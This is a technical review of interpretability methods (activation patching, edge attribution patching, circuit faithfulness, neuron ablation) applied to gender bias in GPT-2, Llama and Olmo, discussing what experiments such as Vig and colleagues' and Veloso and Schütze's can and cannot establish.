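Vig and colleagues call gender bias "synergistic", meaning that some components amplify one another. Their main evidence is that the neurons' separate indirect effects add up to far less than their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the sum is 4.0 and the joint effect is 112.3. In the largest model, the figures are 2.9 and 225.2.

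But a gap like this can arise without any interaction, because the measure is a ratio of probabilities. If 455 neurons each raised the logit difference by 0.01, regardless of what the others did, each one alone would have an indirect effect of exp(0.01) − 1, or about 0.01, and these effects would sum to about 4.6. Patching all the neurons together would raise the logit difference by 4.55, giving a joint effect of exp(4.55) − 1, or about 94. The numbers in this invented example are similar to the published ones.

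*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends logit differences for this reason. Components add their outputs to a running sum, so most patching effects are roughly additive in logits, whereas the effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting probability. The published comparison therefore neither establishes nor rules out synergy among neurons. Even in logits, the total of the individual effects would be hard to interpret. The running sum carries each entry's value forward, so the same entry often has similar effects in neighbouring layers, and adding up all layers counts some influences more than once.

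For the attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, and Vig and colleagues conclude that heads work largely independently. But the total effects on Winobias are small, and a small relative change in the ratio is almost equal to the change in its logarithm. So the heads may appear independent and the neurons synergistic mainly because their effects differ in size.

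The researchers claim that the total effect roughly equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect, which they call "decomposition". This holds by definition for the neurons, since patching all of them leaves no direct effect. For the heads it is an empirical finding. When the researchers patched all heads at once on Winobias, the two effects added up to about the total, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except the distilled one. The direct effect could come from the pronoun's own association with caring.

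The sum works only if a component has the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the model is processing. Vig and colleagues tested this for every head and every Winobias example. The effects under the two prompts roughly followed a line with a slope of 1.04, with considerable scatter (R² = 0.78).

The size of the failure is the interaction, which takes four runs to measure:

interaction = y(both changed) − y(only the component changed) − y(only the rest changed) + y(neither changed)

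Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: the size of the change in the component, the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, and the strongest curvature of the later computation in that region. They argue that this limit explains the Winobias result. Changing "she" to "he" moves the activations only slightly, so the interaction has to be small.

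The result does not hold for the swap from "nurse" to "man". The illustrative head from earlier raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.25. If its contribution in logits is the same on both prompts, holding it at its nurse value lowers the ratio on the man prompt from 13.1 to about 7.3. The direct effect is then 51 and the indirect effect 0.8, which leaves 41 of the total of 92.6 unexplained, even though there is no interaction in logits. Whether the direct and indirect effects add up to the total therefore depends on the swap and the measure as well as on the model.

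### Joint effects and backup components

The direction of a patch also matters. Inserting activations from the man prompt into the nurse run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for the preference for "she". Inserting activations from the nurse prompt into the man run tests whether they are sufficient to produce that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and warn that their results can differ sharply.

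Suppose two heads both carry the information that nurses are usually women, and either one is enough to produce "she". Replacing one of them in the nurse run changes nothing because the other is still there, so replacing heads one at a time would miss both. Inserting either one into the man run would reveal it. If the model needed both heads to produce "she", replacing either one in the nurse run would have an effect, but inserting only one into the man run would not.

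Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two directions on several tasks in GPT-2 small by ranking all heads in both ways. On the gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues, the rankings correlated at 0.603. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task in which the swap only changes a word from singular to plural. A list of the most important heads for gender bias therefore depends noticeably on the direction of the patch. (They call the indirect effect in Pearl's sense "pure" and reserve "natural" for the reverse patch, so the labels in the two papers do not match.)

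The best-documented case of such a discrepancy comes from a task unrelated to gender. The prompt introduces Mary and John and breaks off just before naming the person who receives a drink from John, and GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted one name mover's normal activation into a run on an altered prompt, which raised the logit difference by 2.58. When they replaced that activation in a normal run, the logit difference fell by only 0.29. The head ranked first of the model's 144 heads by the first method and twelfth by the second.

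Such gaps arise partly because some heads act as backups and take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually still visible, but it makes the original head look much less important than it is.

The effects of single heads also don't predict the effects of groups. Replacing the activations of all 26 heads with those from an altered prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads support the right name while the 26 are intact, but push towards the wrong one when the 26 are replaced.

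Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one site at a time cannot in general show whether a head's effect would stay the same after a change elsewhere. They recommend testing this directly by applying the same four-run comparison to two heads, and they tried it on name movers and the heads that feed into them. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, although single combinations deviated by more, with a median maximum of 17.4%. The changes were also small in a preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts, but the comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

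This result is compatible with the seemingly less reassuring ones of Vaidyanathan and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Kadu and colleagues fixed the outputs of two particular heads, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared a head with everything else that changes between two prompts. Interactions can be small within one pair of heads even if they are large across the whole network.

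### Activations that do not belong together

A patched run combines activations from two different inputs, and the model may never produce that combination on an unpatched run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, and one input gives the point (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). A patch that takes the first value from the first input and the second value from the second input produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that for nearly every shape the region of natural values could have, enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside it.

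Replacing a few hundred entries of the embedding for "nurse" with values from "man" is an intervention of this type, but replacing the entire embedding is not, because that is the same as running the model normally on "The man said that".

Moving an activation outside its natural region is often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the direction of the move. But the unusual activation can also trigger a pathway that plays no part in normal processing, so that the output changes as the experimenter predicted but for a different reason. Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to make the question testable by giving a pretrained model hidden pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts. The researchers then know which interventions are misleading and can check whether a detector finds them.

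Choosing a suitable swap can reduce the problem. Some researchers create the second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings instead of replacing a word. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods identified different heads on the task with Mary and John, and that noise appeared to disrupt some heads' normal behaviour. They recommend replacing words with similar ones, as the gender experiments do.

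Patching with a word swap can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about the country each of them leads. The patches reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the model answer with a country. Similarly, replacing "nurse" with "man" will not reveal the components that make GPT-2 continue with a pronoun rather than another kind of word.

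Even the logit difference can produce a false positive. GPT-2 strongly prefers "she" after "nurse", so a patch that damages the model and flattens its predictions will bring the two pronouns closer together. The patched component then appears to carry gender bias. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately. If "she" has become less likely and "he" has not become more likely, the patch may only have damaged the model.

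## Tracing the connections between components

Patching components one at a time can identify which ones matter, but not how they work together. Suppose that patching either an MLP block in layer 3 or a head in layer 10 shifts GPT-2 from "she" towards "he". The block might supply the information that the head copies to the last position, or the two might affect the pronoun by separate routes. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by patching an edge, a connection that carries one component's output into a later component. The head in layer 10 then receives the MLP block's output from the "man" run, while all other components still receive the block's output from the "nurse" run. If "he" becomes more likely relative to "she", the route through that head matters. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls this technique path patching. The usual goal is to find a circuit, a small set of components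 and edges that carries out a particular behaviour.

The difficulty is the number of edges. Every component reads the running sum, so an edge runs from each component to every later one, and each head has three separate inputs. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but counted this way it has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024). The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 1.6 million edges.

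ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests edges one at a time and removes those whose replacement barely changes the output. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that ACDC took about five hours on a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while two methods that estimate these effects from gradients took less than ten seconds.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

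Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the separate run for each patch with an estimate. Let M be the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and let z be a component's activation on the nurse prompt and z′ its activation on the man prompt. The gradient of M lists how fast M changes as each entry of the activation changes. If M were a straight-line function of the activation, the gradient would predict the result of the patch exactly:

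M(z′) ≈ M(z) + (z′ − z) · gradient of M at z

The estimated effect of the patch is the dot product of the change in activation and the gradient, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This first-order Taylor approximation ignores any curvature between z and z′.

Running the model once on each prompt gives z and z′ for every component. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the gradients. These computations are enough for any number of estimates.

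Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v,

EAP score = (output of u on "man" − output of u on "nurse") · gradient of M at the input of v

The formula works because u's output is one term in the sum that enters v. Replacing that term changes v's input by exactly the difference in the first bracket, and only the effect on later computation needs an approximation.

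Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. On the one task where they checked the accuracy of individual EAP scores, however, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. A rough ranking can evidently be enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones.

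### Where the plain gradient misleads

The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the original activation. Suppose two edges, A and B, each carry a single number, a and b respectively. A contributes 2 × min(a, 1) to the logit difference, so its contribution stops growing once a reaches 1. B contributes 0.25 × b, without limit. On the nurse prompt a is 4 and b is 2, and on the man prompt both are 0.

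| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of the patch | −2 | −0.5 |
| Gradient on the nurse prompt | 0 | 0.25 |
| EAP score | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average gradient over five blends | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| EAP-IG score | −1.6 | −0.5 |

Edge A matters four times as much as edge B, but changing *a* slightly when it is near 4 makes no difference, so EAP gives edge A a score of zero. An experimenter who kept only the higher-scoring edge would keep B, the less important one.

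Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps:

blend k = "man" embeddings + (k/m) × ("nurse" embeddings − "man" embeddings)

EAP-IG score = (output of u on "man" − output of u on "nurse") · average gradient at the input of v over blends 1 to m

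With m = 1, the only blend is the nurse prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If a rises evenly along the blends in the example, its values are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 2 at the first value and 0 at the other four, so the average gradient is 0.4. The score is −4 × 0.4 = −1.6, close to the true effect, and A ranks above B. In a real network, the activations may not change evenly, so the correction is less reliable than in this example.

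Averaging also works with measures that EAP cannot use at all, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far a patch moves the model's whole next-word distribution. The KL divergence is zero before any patch and cannot be negative, so its gradient at the original prompt is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching effects on all six tasks, and tracked them more closely than EAP scores did. On a grammar task, circuits of fewer than 1,000 edges selected using EAP failed completely, partly because the EAP score was too low for the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block.

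Most of this work scores a model's choice between single tokens, which suits pronouns. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends attribution patching to answers that are several tokens long.

### Choosing a circuit and testing its faithfulness

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the highest absolute scores. Using absolute scores retains edges that work against the behaviour as well as those that support it. Selecting edges this way can leave fragments that connect to nothing, so Hanna and colleagues instead start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. They found that their method produced more faithful circuits, but Wu and Barez found that it made little difference on three tasks, including gender bias, and took far longer to run.

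Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is intact. The experimenter runs the model on the nurse prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its activation from the man prompt. With M as before,

faithfulness = (M of the circuit − M on "man") / (M on "nurse" − M on "man")

For GPT-2, M, the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", is 1.98 after "nurse" and −2.57 after "man". A circuit with an M of 1.3 after "nurse" has a faithfulness of (1.3 + 2.57)/(1.98 + 2.57), or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aim for this level with 1% to 2% of the edges. The circuit makes "she" about 3.7 times as likely as "he", compared with 7.2 times in the full model.

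The meaning of "man" inflates this score, just as it inflates the total effect. A circuit that favored neither pronoun after "nurse" would still score 2.57/4.55, or 0.56. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *MIB* that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task.

Hanna and colleagues tested gender bias as one of six tasks, using prompts from Vig and colleagues. They kept equal numbers of stereotypically male and female professions, which cut the set from 2,704 prompts to 986. Both EAP and EAP-IG found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8. Below about 500 edges, the circuits from both methods did somewhat worse than circuits built from real patching scores, so EAP-IG's averaged gradient does not fully replace patching on this task.

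An incomplete circuit can still score highly. If it lacks both a component that favours "she" and one that opposes it, the effects of the two omissions would cancel out. The score also depends on how many edges the experimenter keeps. *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing such methods, therefore measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues report the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well, and the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the full model. The second measure suits research on bias better, because a circuit that is more biased than the model is also a poor explanation of the model.

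In their tests, the best methods were those based on attribution and those that learn which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark improved circuits by combining several scoring methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

### Three searches for the heads behind a pronoun

Before these gradient methods were common, Chintam and colleagues compared three slower ways to locate gender bias in GPT-2 small. They ran all three on their 5,083 profession prompts and patched activations only at the last word.

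One method was the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues, from which they took the ten heads with the largest indirect effects. Another was ACDC, set to remove any edge whose replacement changed the difference between the pronouns' probabilities by less than 0.01. The last was their own method, DiffMask+, which addresses a weakness of ranking heads one by one, namely that the ten best heads need not form the best group of ten. It gives each head a mask value m between 0 and 1 and mixes the head's two outputs:

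masked output = (1 − m) × output on the original prompt + m × output on the counterfactual prompt

Training then adjusts all the mask values together. It rewards a large shift towards the anti-stereotypical pronoun and penalises both the number of heads in use and any change to the model's other predictions.

Five heads were in the top ten for all three methods. Three random sets of ten would share even one head only about once in twenty draws, so five is far more than chance would produce. But the methods used the same prompts and the same swap, so the overlap doesn't show that these heads matter for other forms of gender bias. DiffMask+ also chose four heads that neither of the other methods chose.

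Most of the heads were in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues had found their heads in the middle layers, but they used the Winobias sentences and a pronoun swap. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the late heads carry gender information from the profession to the end of the sentence. Together with the strong early effects that Vig and colleagues found at the profession, this suggests that the early layers process the word "nurse" and later heads move the result to where the model predicts the pronoun.

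### What retraining the located heads achieved

Chintam and colleagues then tested whether knowing where the bias was located helped them repair the model. They trained GPT-2 further on about 26,000 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, updating only selected parts of the model. They repeated each experiment five times.

Each of the three bias scores in the table is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 0.5 means no overall preference. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text. BLiMP is a grammar test scored by accuracy.

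| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Perplexity | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 | 0.80 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 | 0.77 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 | 0.77 |
| Whole ACDC circuit | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 32.89 | 0.76 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 | 0.77 |
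| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 | 0.77 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 | 0.78 |

The located heads helped on CrowS-Pairs, where random heads made no difference. On the Professions prompts, which the researchers had used to find the heads, they beat random heads by one or two percentage points. On Winobias, random heads did slightly better. All the improvements were small, and GPT-2 still preferred the stereotypical pronoun in more than 80% of the Professions prompts.

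Retraining ten heads damaged general language ability much less than retraining the whole model, raising perplexity by about 17% instead of 44%. But retraining ten random heads raised it just as much, so the damage was smaller because few parameters changed, not because they were the right ones. Retraining the last four attention layers, which requires only a rough idea of where the bias is, raised perplexity the least.

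The paper's results for the heads from the ACDC circuit match those for mediation analysis in every column. The reported overlaps imply that the two sets of heads differ, so one row may be a copy of the other. Chintam and colleagues cite a study in which where a causal method located a fact did not predict where editing it would work, and the same may be true of bias.

### Gender directions inside a head

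In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues described a preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small. Their prompts were tag questions such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". The name determines the answer, so the task tests whether the model predicts the right pronoun, not whether it reproduces a stereotype about professions.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used this task to look for units smaller than a head. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, splits the matrix with which a head transforms its information into a sum of simpler operations:

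head output = sum over k of (strength k) × (reading k) × (output direction k)

The strengths and output directions are fixed once training ends, and only the readings, each a single number, depend on the prompt. Multiplying an output direction by the table that GPT-2 uses to compute its logits shows which words that direction promotes.

Several directions promoted gendered words. One in layer 10 raised "her", "she" and "herself", with an average reading of 0.65 on prompts about women and −0.27 on prompts about men. A much stronger direction in layer 11 promoted similar words, but its average readings were 0.77 on prompts about women and 0.76 on prompts about men. It favoured feminine words almost equally on every prompt, so it could not help determine which pronoun the model produced. Someone who looked only at the promoted words would have identified it as a gender direction.

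Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the readings of the gender directions with their averages from prompts about the other gender. They also multiplied the resulting change by factors of up to 20.

| Size of the change | "he" flipped to "she" | "she" flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

The swap thus worked perfectly in both directions only when the change was amplified to several times its natural size. The average logit difference shifts by 5.37 between prompts about men and prompts about women. Without amplification, the swap covered 68% of that gap for the men and 34% for the women, so other parts of the model must carry much of the information, especially in prompts about women.

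Amplifying the change to five times its natural size moved the logit difference for the prompts about men from 2.53 in favour of "he" to 11.80 in favour of "she". On real prompts about women, the model favours "she" by only 2.84. The amplified result shows that these directions can control the pronoun, but activations this extreme are weak evidence of how the model normally computes it.

### A circuit for one prompt

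The circuits above describe what a model does on average over hundreds of prompts. Wu and Barez look for a circuit that explains a single answer. The usual faithfulness score becomes erratic in this setting, because its denominator can be very small. Three circuits for multiple-choice questions scored 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57 on a scale where 1 should mean a perfect match. Their replacement measures the distance from the full model and cuts off at zero:

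deviation faithfulness = 1 − |M of the model − M of the circuit| / |M on the original prompt − M on the counterfactual prompt|

In one of their examples, "The doctor said that", they replace "doctor" with "woman". Using EAP-IG, they found a circuit of 100 edges, about 0.3% of those in GPT-2 small, with a deviation faithfulness above 0.9. They interpreted the circuit with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that tends to represent one concept.

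Features related to doctors and medicine dominated the early part of the circuit, though a feature related to women appeared in the first layer. Features related to men became more prominent from the middle layers on. The attention block in layer 4 contained all three kinds and fed many later components. The MLP blocks in layers 5 and 11 had male features but no female ones, while every component with female features also had male ones.

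This single prompt about a male-stereotyped profession is not enough to conclude that GPT-2 treats "male" as the default, and "The nurse said that" might give the opposite result. Wu and Barez also recorded only the five most active features per word. A female feature appeared in a later MLP block although neither of the two components feeding it in the circuit showed one, so either the circuit or the list of features was incomplete.

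They also tested whether gender features could help reduce bias. They started with the 50 prompts on which GPT-2's two pronoun probabilities differed by more than 0.5. For each prompt, they built ten candidate circuits from the original and nine paraphrases, then kept the 32 prompts with at least one highly faithful circuit. Switching off the gender features found in the most faithful circuit reduced the logit difference by 0.81 on average, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful one, so faithfulness indicates which circuits are worth acting on. However, the gap between the two probabilities fell by only 0.063 from an average of 0.542.

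### Heads, edges, neurons, directions or features

The best units to score depend on the study's purpose. Attention heads are few enough to patch individually, convenient to retrain, and the only units that move information between words. But one head can have several functions. Ahmad and colleagues found a head in layer 9 with one direction that separates names from actions, another that singles out names, and a third that responds to the first word of any text. Switching off the head would remove all three directions.

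Edges are the right unit for studying routes, such as whether a late attention head depends on an early MLP block. They are harder to use for repairing a model, because retraining changes the parameters of components rather than connections. Circuits with hundreds of edges are also hard for a person to read.

Neurons are part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. The standard objection, which Zhang and colleagues set out, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be small even when neurons are the unit, and tests replacing the ordinary gradient in EAP and EAP-IG with a modified one called RelP.

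Sparse autoencoder features come closest to readable concepts, which is why Wu and Barez could label parts of their circuit "male" or "doctor". But an autoencoder reproduces the activation imperfectly, and whatever it leaves out may matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives this leftover part its own score. It learns importance scores for several kinds of unit and compares them with gradient-based ones. For GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez could find autoencoders only for whole attention blocks, so they could not be certain which head a feature belonged to.

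On *MIB*, features from sparse autoencoders were no better at isolating a chosen concept than neurons, meaning single entries of an activation vector, as in the work of Vig and colleagues. Distributed alignment search worked best. It learns directions from pairs of prompts that differ in the chosen concept. This suits gender because such pairs are easy to write, but the experimenter has to know in advance which concept to look for. Singular directions need no such pairs because they come from the model's weights, but they may not match a meaningful concept.

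## Telling a stereotype from knowledge of gender

A circuit found by replacing "nurse" with "man" may carry the stereotype about nurses, the meaning of "man", or both. Even a model with no stereotype about nurses would respond strongly to this swap. The difference matters when repairing the model, because a good repair would stop it from favouring "she" after "The nurse said that" but not after "My sister said that".

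To separate stereotypes from knowledge of gender, researchers can trace one circuit with prompts in which gender is only a stereotype and another with prompts in which gender is part of a word's meaning. They count the edges the circuits share and run each circuit on the other's task. If the model handles stereotypes separately, the circuits should share few edges and do badly at each other's tasks. Veloso and Schütze made this comparison with GKnow, their collection of prompts about gender.

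### Prompts with and without a stereotype

GKnow sorts its prompts by the clue to a person's gender and by the kind of word the model should predict. These are simplified examples for two kinds of answer:

| Clue to gender | Answer is a pronoun | Answer is a gender label |
|---|---|---|
| Gender word | The woman is nice, isn't [she] | |
| Pronoun | | She identifies as [female] |
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
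| Noun with factual gender | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
| Stereotype | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

Other prompts ask for a name, a noun such as "mother", or a stereotyped word such as "nurse". A prompt counts as stereotypical if either the clue or the answer is a stereotype. The stereotyped words are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, including "nurturing" and "assertive". Veloso and Schütze count names as factual information about gender, though they acknowledge a name can mislead.

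The study used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in the full collection and ran them on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Both models assigned probabilities of about 0.2% or less to the expected names and nouns, so the main circuit analysis covers only pronouns and gender labels.

For each type of prompt, Veloso and Schütze ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour, increasing the size in steps of 10,000 edges. In models this large, 10,000 edges are less than 1% of the total, and 100,000 are less than 7%.

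### What the circuits share

Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In Llama, the circuit for stereotypes and the circuit for nouns with factual gender had an overlap of 0.46 when the answer was a pronoun and 0.42 when it was a gender label. In Olmo, the overlaps were 0.42 and 0.39. Two circuits each containing a random 7% of the edges would have an overlap of only about 0.04.

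In the task-exchange experiment with Llama, the stereotype circuit had faithfulness scores of 0.89 for pronouns and 0.80 for gender labels on its own task.

| Answer | Clue in the factual prompts | Stereotype circuit on the factual task | Factual circuit on the stereotype task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | Gender word | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Pronoun | Name | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Pronoun | Noun | 0.87 | 0.75 |
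| Gender label | Pronoun | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Gender label | Name | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Gender label | Noun | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypical and factual gender are "severely entangled". The stereotype circuits perform every factual task well, which supports this conclusion. The factual circuits do worse on the stereotype tasks in all six rows. Olmo shows the same asymmetry, though it is small for pronouns.

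One explanation is that the model needs extra steps to get from "nurse" to "female", and then uses the same route to the answer as it does for "sister". Another is that the stereotype circuits are larger. The stereotype circuit for gender labels reached 1.00 on prompts where the clue was a pronoun, yet its overlap with the circuit for those prompts was 0.08. We would see this if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside one about twelve times its size.

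The lower scores in the last column may also be too high, because the meaning of "man" inflates faithfulness. In the GPT-2 example, a circuit with no stereotype still scored 0.56. Llama's figures will differ, but a score of 0.55 on the stereotype task is weak evidence that a circuit carries any stereotype.

### Whether shared edges mean a shared mechanism

Both kinds of prompt end in the same words, so some overlap is inevitable. Whatever the clue, the model must at some point make "she" more likely than "he", and it may well use the same components to do so.

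Veloso and Schütze found a neuron of this kind in Olmo's last layer. It lowers the scores of "she", "her", "herself" and "woman", and it ranks as important for predicting pronouns after both factual and stereotypical clues. Such a neuron would be useful however the model had inferred a gender, so its presence in both circuits doesn't show that the model stores the stereotype about nurses together with the meaning of "sister".

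The published figures roughly suggest that the overlap between circuits depends more on the answer than on whether the clue is a stereotype. In Llama, the stereotype circuits for pronouns and for gender labels rely on the same stereotypes but produce different words, and they overlap by 0.11. The pronoun circuits for stereotypes and for factual nouns produce the same words from different clues, and they overlap by 0.46. In Olmo the figures are 0.23 and 0.42. The exchanges fit this pattern. Averaged over all combinations, Llama's pronoun circuits score 0.85 on pronoun tasks and 0.46 on gender-label tasks. The wording of the prompts may also contribute, since many gender-label prompts are questions and the pronoun prompts are unfinished sentences.

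The choice of swap adds to the overlap. For the counterfactual prompts, Veloso and Schütze generally replaced both "nurse" and "sister" with the same kind of word, such as "man", so both circuits will include edges that respond to "man". This may explain why, for gender labels in Llama, the circuit for factual nouns overlaps more with the stereotype circuit (0.42) than with the circuits for names (0.17) and pronouns (0.16), even though those are also factual.

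A better-controlled experiment would replace "nurse" with "carpenter" and "sister" with "brother", so that each swap involves either stereotypical or factual gender, not both. It would also add a task in which the model produces "she" or "he" without inferring anyone's gender, for example by copying the pronoun from an earlier line. Comparing the copying circuit with the others would show how much of their overlap comes from producing these two words.

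Suppose the stereotype and factual circuits shared many edges that the copying circuit lacked, especially in early layers at the position of the noun. If switching those edges off removed the model's preference for "she" after both "nurse" and "sister" but left it able to copy pronouns, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If switching off the edges found only in the stereotype circuit made "he" and "she" about equally likely after "nurse" without changing the preference after "sister", the stereotype would be separable from knowledge of gender.

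### Switching off neurons

Ablation means switching a component off by setting its activation to zero or to an average. Researchers proposed it as a way to reduce bias without further training. An early paper, *The Devil Is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested BERT and RoBERTa with prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank, and looked for neurons that widened the difference between the model's probabilities for two groups. For gender, BERT had only about one such neuron per set of prompts on average.

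When Liu and colleagues set the neurons they had found to zero, RoBERTa's stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 62.5 to 57.4, where 50 is ideal, and its language score barely changed. A cruder version, which switched off every neuron important for either group, lowered the stereotype score to 53.8 but cut the language score from 91.7 to 30.6. They therefore knew that indiscriminate ablation could badly damage a model, but they did not test whether the model still had knowledge of which words are male or female by definition.

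Later methods added filters. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, start with 150 candidate neurons, switch each one off separately, and keep 50 based on the effects on gender bias and arithmetic. This protects neurons needed for arithmetic, but a neuron that helps turn "sister" into "she" could easily be among the 50.

Veloso and Schütze tested ablation on both kinds of gender. They ranked the neurons inside the MLP blocks by their influence on gender labels after stereotyped words, then set the top 10 or the top 50 to zero. With 50 neurons switched off, Llama divided its probability among three possible answers as follows, in per cent:

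| Answer | Stereotypical prompts, before | Stereotypical prompts, after | Factual prompts, before | Factual prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.66 | 47.03 | 91.49 | 79.86 |
| Opposite gender | 28.90 | 23.81 | 7.17 | 12.38 |
| Neutral word ("they" or "person") | 3.43 | 29.16 | 1.33 | 7.77 |

The ablation weakened Llama's preference for the expected gender more on factual prompts than on stereotypical ones. On factual prompts, the expected gender went from 12.8 times as likely as the opposite one to 6.5 times, while on stereotypical prompts it went from 2.3 times to 2.0. Llama preferred the expected answer on every factual test prompt before the ablation and on 89.6% of them afterwards. The expected answer did lose more probability on stereotypical prompts, 20.6 percentage points compared with 11.6 on factual ones, but the ablation mostly made the model answer "they"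 or "person" about nurses, which is reasonable.

In Olmo, the same procedure lowered the expected answer's score by 7.4 points on stereotypical prompts and 7.3 on factual ones, so it was not selective even by the simpler measure.

As a control, Veloso and Schütze also switched off 50 random neurons in Llama. This changed nothing, so the ranking did find neurons that matter for gender. In a second control, they switched off 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotypical prompts. The probability of the expected answer rose by 0.3 points on both kinds of prompt, and the preferred answers stayed the same. So in Llama, the neurons with a real influence on stereotyped answers also influenced factual ones.

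The damage depends on how the neurons are ablated. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average activation instead of zero, the loss on factual prompts shrank from 11.6 to 3.3 points in Llama but grew from 7.3 to 32.5 points in Olmo. Some of the damage goes beyond gender. They counted the kinds of words among Olmo's ten most likely continuations of stereotypical pronoun prompts, where a pronoun is the natural continuation. Switching off just five neurons reduced personal pronouns from 308 to 130 and raised base-form verbs from 232 to 344.

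These experiments are good evidence against unfiltered neuron ablation as a repair, however we interpret the circuits. Even if the neurons only help to produce gendered words and the stereotype itself lies elsewhere, switching them off will harm the model's handling of "sister" as well as "nurse".

### How a bias benchmark can hide the damage

Veloso and Schütze tested Llama on 104 StereoSet items before and after ablating 50 neurons. The share of items where Llama preferred the stereotypical word fell from 65.4% to 60.6%, and the share where it preferred the anti-stereotypical word rose from 20.2% to 23.1%. These figures alone suggest a modest success, but the changes in the underlying probabilities were not statistically significant.

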